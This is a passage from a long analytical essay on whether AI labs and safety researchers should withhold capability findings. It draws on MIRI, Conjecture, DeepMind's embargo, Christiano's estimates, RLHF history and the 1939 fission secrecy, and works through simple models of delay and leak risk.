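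Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier chosen to keep one of his own documents private. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled writing "big blob of compute" around the time the Transformer appeared. In it, he argued that the amount of computing power and data matters more than clever design. He showed it to only a few people, partly because he admired Leo Szilard, a physicist who had kept early discoveries about nuclear weapons secret. Competitors would have learned from the document where to spend their money, even though it contained no recipe. By 2023 he still hadn't published it, though he doubted that anyone would learn anything new from it.

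OpenAI's 2018 charter describes publishing most of its research as a public good, but predicts that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards will become more important. This separates safety research from the rest much as Anthropic does. However, the charter only gives a forecast. It doesn't specify who decides whether to withhold a result or what would justify doing so, so OpenAI could publish nearly everything or nearly nothing about its training methods without contradicting it.

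### Commercial secrecy at Google DeepMind

Companies also hide findings to protect their business, and this may now be the more common reason. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper deserved publication. One of the scientists could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers now, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

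The reported purpose was to stop competitors from benefiting. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could continue to contribute to the wider field.

In the earlier model of delay, the motive for secrecy makes no difference to how long competitors have to wait. An embargo of length T only adds another limit:

delay ≤ min( ln(m)/ln(g), L, T )

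If competitors would rediscover a finding in four months, a six-month embargo delays them as long as permanent secrecy would. The embargo gives a shorter delay than permanent secrecy for a finding as large as the Transformer, which was worth about 1.6 years in the earlier example. If nobody else would make that finding for a year, publishing after six months halves the delay.

A company's motive for secrecy affects what else it hides. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Such results can embarrass a company or start a quarrel with a rival, but they may help other people avoid harm. Conjecture's policy explicitly excludes public relations and reputational problems from its definition of a hazard.

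Commercial secrecy also gives a company no reason to limit its own use of a finding. The company would put the reordered training data into its next model at once. An operator worried about hazards has to ask whether its next model will be safe, and it might share the finding with a trusted safety group that a purely commercial operator would not tell.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company withholds capability findings for safety or for commercial advantage, and both motives may apply. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it has a commercial interest in not publishing capabilities research as well as its stated reason. Better evidence would come from cases where the two motives conflict, such as a company publishing a safety finding that hurts its sales, or withholding a capability finding it could have used to attract staff or investors.

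Staff turnover undermines either kind of secrecy. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports the British data company Zeki Data's analysis of researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Of those who left in the latest 12 months, 60% went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

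Zeki's researchers suggest that the stricter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. If so, the rules partly defeat their purpose, because researchers who leave take their knowledge with them. The data cannot show that the rules caused the departures, and current and former staff also mentioned competitors' pay, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Nobody has measured how much confidential knowledge the departing researchers took with them.

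### What applies in 2026

Public statements only partly show which rules are in force today. The accounts from MIRI and Conjecture describe their practices in 2018 and 2022 respectively, and either organisation may have changed its practice since. Nolan's August 2026 article describes the tightening at DeepMind but does not establish whether the six-month embargo still applies.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). OpenAI's charter was still on its website afterwards. None of the five principles deals with publishing or withholding research. Altman does call the company's earlier nervousness about releasing its GPT-2 model "a misplaced worry", but that worry was about a finished model and what people might do with it, not about a training method.

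Anthropic's latest commitments are more specific about safety information than about capability findings. The 2026 version of its scaling policy requires the company to publish Risk Reports, which explain the dangers its models pose and why it believes the benefits justify them. The company may redact sensitive information, including details of its training methods, so readers can examine its reasoning about risk without learning how to train the model.

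LawZero, the organisation behind the Scientist AI, doesn't appear to have stated a policy on capability findings. Its researchers have described a deployment layer that could withhold an answer, but their description leaves open who would write the rules for withholding, who would hear about a withheld finding and how anyone could get it released. These questions will matter if LawZero builds the system, because the 2025 proposal included using it to design smarter AI.

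### A proposal for outside review

Under all these arrangements, the organisation that made the finding largely decides whether to keep it secret. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, worries that researchers could use an exception for hazardous information to hide whatever they like. He proposes making them justify each restriction to a committee, as part of a broader code for how safety researchers should document and check their claims.

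The committee would include at least the study's lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the knowledge is proprietary, but it would still need a named external reviewer whenever the research claims to reduce the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. If a developer or government would use the research to justify deploying or regulating a system, the case would go to a standing body that keeps minutes, similar to the boards that approve medical experiments.

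For each restriction, the committee would have to complete and sign a form covering five points:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or controlled access could reduce it
- which disclosure level applies
- when, or under what conditions, the committee will reconsider.

Any missing point is a reason to refuse the restriction. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants secrecy, whereas Conjecture puts it on anyone who wants to open up a project. Navaie's four disclosure levels are full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release.

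A public log would then list each restriction with its level, its review date, its basic rationale, the categories of material withheld and the names of the committee members who signed. The restricted content would stay private. Anyone could challenge the restriction, the committee's independence, or a failure to lift the restriction after its review date. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision.

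The log makes secrecy easier to check, but it could also reveal information to competitors. If it records that a laboratory has withheld a training method until next March, competitors learn that the laboratory has found one worth hiding. Conjecture would avoid such an entry, since it ideally wants nobody outside a secret project to know even how many secret projects exist. Broader categories in the log would reveal less, but would also make a restriction harder to challenge.

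Navaie designed the procedure for research that makes claims about safety, so it would cover the reordered training data only if that were part of the evidence for such a claim. The form covers misuse but not how soon competitors would make the finding anyway, although the benefit of withholding a capability finding depends heavily on that. It also has no separate entry for the benefits of publication. Navaie tested his wider scoring system on eight papers but has not tested the committee procedure.

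For each arrangement, the table shows what happens to a capability finding by default, who decides, who may know about it while it is restricted, and how it can become public.

| Arrangement | Default | Decision-maker | Audience | Route to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 | Internal | MIRI; no named person or body | MIRI staff, possibly trusted outside groups | Explicit decision, usually for a specific safety benefit |
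| Conjecture, 2022 | Secret if the project could conceivably advance capabilities | Project leader and coordinator | Named individuals, or listed groups if private | Consent of all members and the coordinator to make it private; then all members and a strong majority of outside reviewers to publish |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Generally unpublished | The company, with formal review of hard cases | Not stated | Case-by-case weighing of safety benefit against acceleration |
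| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Most research published, with less expected over time | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, as reported in 2025 | Six-month embargo on strategic generative-AI papers | Often several members of staff | Not reported | Internal approval and the end of the embargo |
| Navaie's proposal, 2026 | Public unless a committee approves a restriction | Committee with an independent reviewer | Depends on the level; may include vetted outsiders | Scheduled review or a successful challenge |

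## The case that withholding findings helps safety

MIRI and Conjecture restricted their research because they feared what other developers would do with it. The argument behind such rules has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers need time to work out how to make very capable AI systems safe.
2. Capability developers outnumber safety researchers and can put a new finding to use sooner.
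3. Nobody can take a finding back after releasing it.
4. Therefore, anyone who doubts that a finding would help safety more than capabilities should withhold it.

The argument seems to apply well to the finding about reordered training data, since competitors would benefit from it and an operator that waits can still publish it next year.

### What extra time is worth

A forum writer who asked researchers in 2024 to stop publishing ideas about AI argued that alignment researchers don't have to succeed as fast as possible, as long as they succeed before somebody builds a superintelligence that nobody can control.

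A month's delay helps only if researchers use it well, and its value depends on when it comes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, thinks safety work becomes much more productive as dangerous systems get closer, because researchers can then study the problems directly. He also thinks faster progress now leads to slower progress later, because it takes time to raise money, train people and build computers, however impressive today's models are.

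Suppose that a finding makes AI look a year more advanced but brings dangerous AI only half a year closer. Researchers lose a year of work on today's weaker systems and gain half a year on stronger ones. If a later year is worth w of today's years, the net effect on safety is:

0.5w − 1

The gain and the loss cancel out at w = 2, Christiano's example, but at w = 1 safety researchers lose half a year. In 2023 Christiano guessed that faster progress had been good for safety until around GPT-3 and was now probably bad for it. Conjecture's staff put the turning point at GPT-2. By this reasoning, secrecy is most valuable late in AI development, when each month is worth more and little time remains for progress to slow down again.

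Andrea Miotti of Conjecture argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that even small advances matter because progress compounds. Commenters pointed out that this doesn't follow if capabilities C grow exponentially (dC/dt = kC). As in the earlier model of delay, a finding then brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, whether it appears now or in five years.

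One commenter suggested that early advances might matter more under hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with capability. If capability C follows dC/dt = kC², it becomes infinite after a finite time. If R years remain until then, multiplying C by m reduces the remaining time to R/m years. A 1% improvement therefore saves 36 days if made with ten years remaining, but less than four days with one year remaining.

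A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological progress, reported in the same discussion that large past advances did not seem to change the rate of later progress. This supports the critics only weakly, because the analysis was informal and used little data. It also provides little evidence about a future in which AI systems do much of the research, where hyperbolic growth is more plausible.

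Secrecy may also give the leading developer more time for safety work. Bostrom warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about science and source code could intensify competition around the time advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be unable to use any safety method that takes time or limits performance. For example, a developer with a six-month lead could spend five months testing its system and still finish first. If publication cut the lead to one month, the developer would lose the race by running the same tests.

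This is a reason for secrecy even if secrecy doesn't change when advanced AI arrives. But it assumes that the leader would use the time for safety, and secrecy protects a careless leader's advantage equally well. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly beneficial, and he expected most short-term effects of openness to be good. His analysis therefore gives more reason to withhold the reordered training data than to withhold the honesty method the operator was testing.

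### Who benefits from publication

Publishing a dangerous finding can also help people defend against it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe examine when this benefit outweighs the harm. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing its GPT-2 language model, and noticed that both sides of the debate had borrowed their ideas from computer security.

Security researchers often publish software flaws after giving the software's maker time to prepare. The maker can usually write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, so publishing it often helps defenders more than attackers.

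Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which are much harder to fix than software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the reasonable habit of treating a familiar voice as evidence of who is calling. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. Their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish, because they set aside the wider benefits of openness, such as economic growth and scientific progress.

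Their main subject is deliberate misuse, although an appendix suggests that the framework also applies to negligent users. The framework fits the training trick fairly well. They observe that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Similarly, knowing how a careless competitor trained its model more cheaply would do little to protect anyone from that model. The main defensive benefit would be cheaper experiments for safety teams.

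Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help people in a "Goldilocks zone" most, those who are capable enough to use a finding but not to discover it. A leading laboratory might find a training trick on its own, while a hobbyist couldn't afford a large training run. The biggest beneficiary would probably be a developer with plenty of chips and a weak research team. The case for secrecy depends on whether such developers are also the careless ones.

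Capability developers also have to notice the finding and believe it. Critics of the 2024 forum post replied that researchers ignore most new ideas because there are far too many to try, and that knowledge of which ones work is scarce. The disappointing retests by Zhao and colleagues support this.

This argument supports publishing speculation more than publishing results. If a research AI tested the training trick at several scales and published what it found, it would give competitors the knowledge they lack. Some alignment researchers also worry less about the average engineer than about a few pioneers who already know what they need and will search obscure papers for it.

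People also disagree about whether to count what others will publish. Shevlane and Dafoe would count the chance that a potential misuser discovers something independently, but not the chance that another researcher soon publishes it. They want each researcher to ask what they would want the whole field to do. Miotti similarly argues that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration because someone else would cause it anyway, the total could be large.

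The counterfactual lead time L in the earlier model accounts for both publication by another group and independent discovery by competitors. Suppose that another group will publish the training trick in four months, but that competitors would need a year to discover it themselves. If both groups withhold it, L rises from four months to a year. For a finding that cuts training costs threefold, this raises the maximum delay from 122 days to 148. One operator acting alone gets only the shorter delay. Ignoring other groups' publications therefore makes sense when a field is agreeing on a common rule, but it would mislead an operator predicting the effect of its own secrecy.

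### Irreversibility and doubt

An operator can usually publish a withheld finding later, but it cannot undo publication. Suppose there is a 20% chance that publishing a finding would do 10 units of harm and an 80% chance that it would do 2 units of good. Publishing immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, and permanent secrecy has a value of zero. If three months of review would determine which case applies but reduce the benefit by a quarter, the operator could wait and publish only if the finding was beneficial, for an expected value of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

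Waiting is better here because the operator learns something and then acts on it. If it learned nothing, waiting would only delay the same decision. The fact that publishing can't be undone is therefore a stronger argument for a temporary hold than for indefinite secrecy, particularly when competitors will soon find the result themselves.

The possible harm also has to be large. A commenter on *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a forum post urging caution about publishing, pointed out that almost any internet comment has irreversible consequences.

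Miotti would still put a heavy burden of proof on anyone who deliberately advances capabilities to help alignment. Money and prestige encourage people to find reasons for doing so, and any group can go ahead without the others' agreement. If ten groups each have a harmful finding, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it, the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

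One critic replied that alignment researchers often feel the opposite pressure, because their friends disapprove of capability work and they fear contributing to a catastrophe. That may be true at a safety nonprofit, but Miotti's account of the incentives seems more accurate for a company that sells AI models.

The 2024 forum writer went further and described basically all ideas about AI as potentially hazardous. The writer wanted researchers to ask whether an idea helps alignment more than capabilities, thought the answer was almost always no, and said they should share ideas only with trusted colleagues. The writer admitted that no system for such sharing existed and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves until one did. On this view, researchers shouldn't publish an idea just because its effect on capabilities is small. But a rule that ignores the size of the harm gives them no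 way to weigh it against the safety work that secrecy prevents.

### Christiano's estimate

In a reply to *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Christiano tried to estimate how much harm safety researchers do by accident. His model has three quantities:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He suggests 1% or 10%, depending on who counts.
- B is how much they accelerate capabilities when they ignore the side effects of their projects, relative to what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guesses 10%.
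- C is how many months of safety progress it takes to make up for bringing capabilities forward by one month. He guesses 10.

The harm from these side effects, as a share of the value of the safety work, is:

A × B × C

With his figures, this comes to between 1% and 10%. The product A × B also gives a rough estimate of the time lost. If AI would otherwise take ten years to reach some dangerous level, A = 1% and B = 10% would bring that date forward by 0.1% of ten years, or about four days. With A = 10%, it would come about 37 days sooner.

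Christiano expected other safety researchers to disagree most about B. He thought many of them would put it near 100%, or ten times higher for what they considered good alignment work. A value above 100% means safety researchers advance capabilities more by accident than they would on purpose. This could be true if a deep understanding of AI is worth more than the trial and error that drives most capability work.

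| B | Time lost over ten years, A = 1% | Time lost over ten years, A = 10% | Harm as a share of safety benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 days | 37 days | 1–10% |
| 100% | 37 days | 11 months | 10–100% |
| 1,000% | 11 months | 5 years | 100–1,000% |

In the bottom row, the side effects cancel the benefits of safety research even with the lower value of A. The case for withholding therefore depends heavily on a quantity that nobody has measured.

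Christiano thought his figures probably overstated the harm. In calculating them, he assumed that only capability research brings advanced AI closer, but he believed it accounts for less than 30% of the progress, with computing power, experience with products and a growing workforce among the other causes. His final estimate was about 1%. He also thought that avoiding 30% of safety topics would be at least two to four times as damaging as cutting all safety research by 30%.

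However, the average harm per paper can be small even if a few findings are very harmful. Imagine that safety researchers publish 1,000 papers over the ten years and together bring dangerous AI forward by 37 days. If ten papers cause 90% of the effect, each of those ten brings it forward by 3.3 days, and each of the others by about five minutes. With C = 10, one of the ten would have to advance safety work by at least 33 days to justify its publication. Such concentration is plausible, since Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes produced most of the historical improvement in efficiency.

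Christiano's defenders can reply that B is an average that already includes the rare cases, but even a correct average would be a poor guide to a particular finding. He acknowledged that the details of a case could overturn his general expectation, and the reordered training data is not an average safety result. At the fifteenfold annual growth used earlier, a real halving of training costs at the frontier would be worth 93 days, more than the 37 days that Christiano's higher value of A gives for all safety research over a decade. If both calculations are roughly right, safety research should produce such a finding less than once every ten years.

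*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* applies the model to individual publications by asking who would use each one, and for what. Its author found hard numbers "essentially impossible to conjure", and later endorsed the post less strongly after deciding that a newcomer to the field couldn't judge how hazardous a piece of research might be.

### Training on human feedback

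Safety researchers at OpenAI, including Christiano, did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which later became part of ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano defended the work he did on the technique between 2017 and 2020. He wanted to study harder problems, such as how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they struggle to judge, and believed researchers needed a working basic method first.

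He argued that other developers would have adopted the technique once it became commercially important, and that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well. Avoiding the technique might also have created an overhang, where AI systems could already do more than people realised. Progress would then have been slower at first and more abrupt once people noticed. Miotti replied that there is no clear difference between removing an overhang and discovering a new capability.

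Another critic, Oliver Habryka, thought feedback training was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and estimated that it had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated one to four weeks and gave more credit to the free, convenient chat interface and improvements in the underlying model.

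Members of OpenAI's safety team later applied feedback training to the company's products, and the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. Any estimate of how much feedback training contributed to that success is conjecture, because OpenAI didn't release an otherwise identical ChatGPT without it.

Habryka thought Microsoft's early Bing chatbot came close to such a comparison. He believed Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, and it behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. But he was relying on another forum member's guess about the training, and others blamed the behavior on poor data.

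Christiano also made what he called a wild guess that his own work on feedback training and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, bringing powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. With A = 1%, his general model gives only 0.1% for all safety researchers together. The two figures cover different periods, and his guess includes language-model work that wasn't purely about safety. Still, the comparison suggests that a few researchers at a leading laboratory can have much more effect than the average implies.

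The two men also disagree about whether the technique would have arrived soon anyway. Miotti and his colleagues cite chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, as another idea that seemed obvious afterwards but spread slowly. They say that players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on a language model, knew the trick for years before it became widely known. Christiano replies that the laboratories had discussed it many times and that it became popular when models were good enough to benefit from it.

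OpenAI's later o1 model showed that extended reasoning was valuable, but earlier publicity might not have produced such a model sooner, because the underlying models may have been too weak.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, partly to help detect dangerous behaviour. The same understanding might help engineers design better networks. The Stanford designers of Hyena said it had helped them. In 2023, a commenter who had doubted that interpretability research led to better designs knew of two examples involving language models, both from the same laboratory.

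The designers' acknowledgement is good evidence of where they got the idea, but it is conjecture that they would have taken longer without it. Any effect on frontier AI is also conjecture, and it has probably been small because Hyena hasn't displaced the Transformer.

That record may not last. Engineers have little use for interpretability tools that explain very little, but tools good enough to reveal deception might also show them how to make a model more efficient. Researchers who asked their colleagues about the problem in 2023 expected the benefits and risks to grow together. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing high-risk work to a few trusted people first.

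Nate Soares, who had announced MIRI's secrecy policy in 2018, took a similar position in 2023. He called interpretability some of the best research that many people can pursue in small steps. He thought the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected interpretability researchers to find serious capability improvements before they made AI safe, and wanted them to start working privately before then. He preferred a network across organisations whose members would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

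Soares said openly published capability research was a much more urgent problem than interpretability. He conceded that sharing results could both bring advanced AI closer and improve the chances of a good outcome, but he suspected that in practice it didn't do both.

His plan requires researchers to recognise when to stop publishing. In a separate discussion, one forum member described how they might miss that moment. Each paper looks harmless, so they keep publishing until someone combines the earlier results with a new idea and sees a major improvement in capabilities. By then, 95% of the necessary insights are public, and a stranger could supply the rest. Another participant guessed that publishing 95% of the insights, without an impressive demonstration, would shorten the time until others succeeded by only about 10%. Neither had data, but whether researchers can safely wait before becoming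 secretive depends on how much the published insights help others.

### The fission secrets of 1939–40

Physicists faced a similar choice after discovering that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. If splitting released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. On 2 February 1939, Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading French nuclear physicist, suggesting that scientists in Britain, France and the United States discuss the question privately and publish nothing if the extra neutrons were found. Szilard and Walter Zinn detected them a month later.

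One group then tried to restrict knowledge of chain reactions, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history known as the Smyth Report, the group persuaded Niels Bohr to help, and leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing. Joliot refused, apparently because one letter on the subject had already been published, and the agreement collapsed. A member of the French team, in an interview published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, describes its exchange of results with Enrico Fermi's group in America as "a kind of collaboration by publication". The exchange continued until about September 1939, when the war began.

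Secrecy worked better the following year. Fermi and Szilard had measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons, which determines whether it can help sustain a chain reaction. Their Columbia colleague George Pegram thought they should keep the value secret, and they did. The German physicist Walther Bothe made his own measurement, which wrongly suggested that graphite was unsuitable, and German scientists stopped experimenting with it. The journal *Physical Review* also agreed to withhold important papers. According to *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, a Slashdot summary of an article from the journal's news service, the journal did not publish the discovery of plutonium until months after the bombing of Nagasaki.

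This history shows that one refusal can defeat a voluntary agreement, even among a few laboratories, and that scientists can keep important results secret for years when they share an enemy and journals cooperate. Nobody knows how much the secrecy delayed a German bomb, because it is unclear whether publishing the American figure would have led German physicists to correct Bothe's mistake, or whether they could have built a bomb after correcting it.

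There are more AI developers today than there were fission laboratories in 1939, and they can publish without a journal's permission. A competitor that suspects the order of training data matters can also test the idea cheaply and repeat the test if the result looks odd. The American physicists hid their results from Germany but used them to build a bomb themselves, so their secrecy protected a lead in a race, as commercial secrecy does.

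## The case that withholding findings slows safety work

Walther Bothe's wrong measurement of graphite went uncorrected partly because American physicists kept their better measurement secret. This suited them because they feared a German bomb. Secrecy can also leave safety researchers' mistakes uncorrected, but in that case nobody benefits.

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, gives an unusually full account of the drawbacks of secrecy. Millidge used to work at Conjecture, but he does not name any organisation when describing the problems he saw in AI safety. He initially favoured secrecy but came to think that only exceptional cases justify it, such as a completely new technique that made training 100 times faster.

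### Criticism and duplicated work

Keeping an idea secret leaves fewer people to notice if it is wrong. Conjecture's calculation of how likely a secret is to leak can be extended to the chance of catching an error. Suppose each person who hears about a finding has a 99% chance of keeping it secret and a 20% chance of spotting a serious error in it, all independently.

| People told | Chance that nobody leaks | Chance that someone spots the error |
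|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 67% |
| 15 | 86% | 96% |
| 30 | 74% | 99.9% |

Going from five people to fifteen adds 9 percentage points of leak risk and 29 points of error detection. Another fifteen people add more leak risk than error detection. The figures for small groups probably overstate error detection, because close colleagues tend to share blind spots and outsiders are more likely to question what a team takes for granted.

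Outsiders can catch errors in published machine learning findings. When Wen and colleagues retested new optimizers, they traced many claims of doubled speed to comparisons with a badly tuned version of the old one. They could do this because the inventors had published their work. An operator that hid its reordered training data might make the same mistake and spend years guarding a finding of little value.

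A large company that withholds a finding can ask a separate internal team to repeat the experiment, which recovers much of the benefit of outside checking. Nate Soares also doubted that outsiders could say anything useful about MIRI's half-formed concepts. That is a weaker reason to withhold a training trick, since an outsider with a few chips can test it without understanding the thinking behind it.

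Secrecy also hides failures. If ten safety groups each spend a month on the same bad idea because none can tell the others it failed, they waste nine months of work in total. Academic publishing already has this problem, because researchers struggle to publish negative results. Millidge suspects that many apparent gaps in the literature are places where doctoral students tried something, failed and moved on.

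He adds that people who think an idea is too dangerous to pursue rarely check whether it is new. Several times, he says, someone eventually told him such an idea and he recognised it as one that had been public for years, with mixed results.

In *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a forum discussion of the essay, a reader asked for examples. One commenter, who was not an insider, offered a rumour that people at Conjecture had come up with chain-of-thought prompting and kept quiet about it shortly before other researchers described it publicly. Even if the rumour is true, the idea worked, so the story is evidence that others would soon have found it anyway, not that researchers overrate their secrets. Millidge's claim about reinvented ideas therefore depends on his own recollection.

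### New researchers

Newcomers rely on published work more than established researchers do, because nobody has yet invited them into a trusted group. Millidge expects such groups to be overloaded with requests for feedback, and he doubts that their current members will produce most of the ideas that alignment needs. Einstein was a patent clerk when he made his early discoveries, and he could not have made them if physicists had shared their theories only with professors at a few elite universities. Most of the people who have advanced machine learning since 2012 were not leading experts in it at the time.

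Work on preventing engineered pandemics is a partial comparison, since researchers there worry a great deal about what they publish. One critic of that work within the effective altruism movement complained that junior people deferred to senior ones without understanding their reasons, because senior staff would not write those reasons down and had too little time to explain them in person. The same critic thought public discussion of AI alignment was much healthier. This is one person's impression, but the explanation is plausible, and a shortage of senior people's time would be just as much of a problem in AI.

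Some participants in the forum discussion thought Millidge underrated small groups. They pointed to Claude Shannon, who developed information theory at Bell Labs and, they said, surprised nearly everyone. If alignment needs a few insights of that kind, keeping findings within a small group might not slow their discovery much. But other people would still have to apply them. One commenter noted that Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, invented the first efficient error-correcting code, and took this as evidence that nobody else had been close to the theory. It also suggests that Hamming benefited greatly from working near Shannon.

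Millidge's broader worry is that secrecy among safety researchers would slow their work relative to that of capability researchers, who are more numerous and, when he was writing in 2023, shared their work freely. His argument is less convincing now that Google DeepMind has reportedly tightened its publication rules and other companies publish little about how they train models. Still, a capability researcher at a large company has many colleagues to consult about a confidential result, while an independent safety researcher may have none.

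Tamsin Leake (2024), whose call for silence in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* was described earlier, accepted that it would make alignment harder. Leake still thought this was better than the alternative, partly because alignment researchers are more likely than capability researchers to already have the ideas they need. Leake argued that a focus on alignment goes with better reasoning, but that is a weak basis for asking a whole field to stop publishing.

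### Untested ideas

Leake advised anyone who would find it hard to keep their ideas private to stop thinking about AI and do something else. Critics replied that fear of harmful ideas does more damage than the ideas would. They argued that ideas that greatly improve capabilities are rare and take a lot of insight to produce, and that most published papers contribute nothing to progress. They thought it was bad for alignment researchers to be scared of speaking, and worse for them to be scared of thinking about a subject in case they came up with something dangerous.

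Zhao and colleagues retested 19 Transformer modifications and found that only two convincingly beat the standard model, which supports the critics. Someone who had treated all 19 as hazardous before the retests would have been wrong about most of them. Private hunches are probably wrong even more often, because nobody has tested them.

A cheap test can change a researcher's estimate a lot. Suppose that 10% of promising ideas are real improvements, that a small experiment gives a positive result for 80% of the real ones, and that it also does so for 10% of the others. By Bayes' rule:

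P(real | positive) = 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%

After a negative result, the probability falls to about 2%. An overconfident researcher who starts at 50% would drop to 18% after the same result. If the idea seems too dangerous to test, the researcher stays at 50% and may make decisions based on that estimate.

Millidge thinks social incentives make this overconfidence worse. Claiming to have a dangerous idea makes a person look both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can check the claim. He compares this to a market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced share. Testing the idea would show whether the claim is true, but safety researchers may look down on the test as capability work. The overconfidence is also worse among people outside the leading companies, who often don't know what those companies have already tried.

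MIRI's researchers, by contrast, reported thinking more freely when everything stayed private. The two accounts are compatible, because MIRI's rule applied to publishing, whereas Millidge and Leake's critics mostly object to a reluctance to investigate. An operator that lets its research AI test the reordered training data in private avoids most of this problem, but still needs someone independent to check the comparison.

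Even the critics made an exception for findings like that one. One said that a researcher who discovers a cheap improvement in training and confirms it in small or medium-sized experiments should reconsider publishing it.

### Millidge's test and a reply

Millidge proposes that people call an idea hazardous only when they have strong evidence that it meets four conditions:

1. It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
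2. It works on real systems at scale.
3. The field doesn't already know about it.
4. It has no safety implications that would make it help safety more than capabilities.

The reordered training data fails the second condition on the day it is discovered, because the operator has evidence only from a small run. It might pass all four conditions a few months later, after successful large runs. By then, many employees would know about it, and under a literal reading of the test, nobody would have had grounds to ask them to keep quiet. Temporarily withholding the finding while it is being tested would fix this.

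A reply that appears to be by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, disputes the second condition for a different reason. Byrnes expects advanced AI to need new fundamental ideas. He compares today's systems to aeroplanes and advanced AI to a rocket that nobody has built. An early rocket component would be important progress but wouldn't improve any aeroplane, so a test on current systems would miss this kind of progress towards advanced AI. He worries most about obscure theoretical neuroscience, where researchers may be solving small parts of a problem whose full solution would show how to build advanced AI.

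He also thinks the danger depends on who is speaking and to whom. A stranger who correctly names the next big idea in AI will probably be ignored, because many people make such claims. A famous researcher who says the same thing in a keynote, or anyone who releases working code, may have a real effect.

His objection to the fourth condition is the most relevant to withholding. If capability researchers are likely to find an idea and publish it before advanced AI arrives, he suggests that a safety researcher could withhold it and work on something else in the meantime, even if the idea has some use for safety. This slows safety work little as long as there is other important work to do, and not at all if the idea turns out to be wrong.

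Under the earlier model of delay, this argument has a limit. At fifteenfold annual growth, a finding that halves training costs is worth 93 days. If someone else will publish it in 30 days, withholding it delays competitors by at most 30 days and deprives outside safety researchers of it for just as long. If nobody else will publish it for a year, competitors still lose at most 93 days, but the safety researchers go without it for the whole year. Withholding therefore does little harm when the lead time is short, but it also achieves little. When the lead time is long, the case for publishing depends on how useful the finding is for safety, and outside safety teams would miss the honesty method far more than they would miss cheaper training.

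Byrnes and Millidge disagree less than the forum discussion's title suggests. Millidge begins the essay by stating that real information hazards exist, and the person who started the discussion changed its title after a commenter pointed this out. Byrnes attributes part of the disagreement to their different jobs, since Millidge had worked closer to mainstream capability research.

### MIRI's closed research after 2018

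MIRI is the best-documented case of a safety organisation that kept most of its research private, and the research went badly. It began its new projects in 2017 and announced the secrecy policy in 2018. In December 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* quoted Soares as saying that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed".

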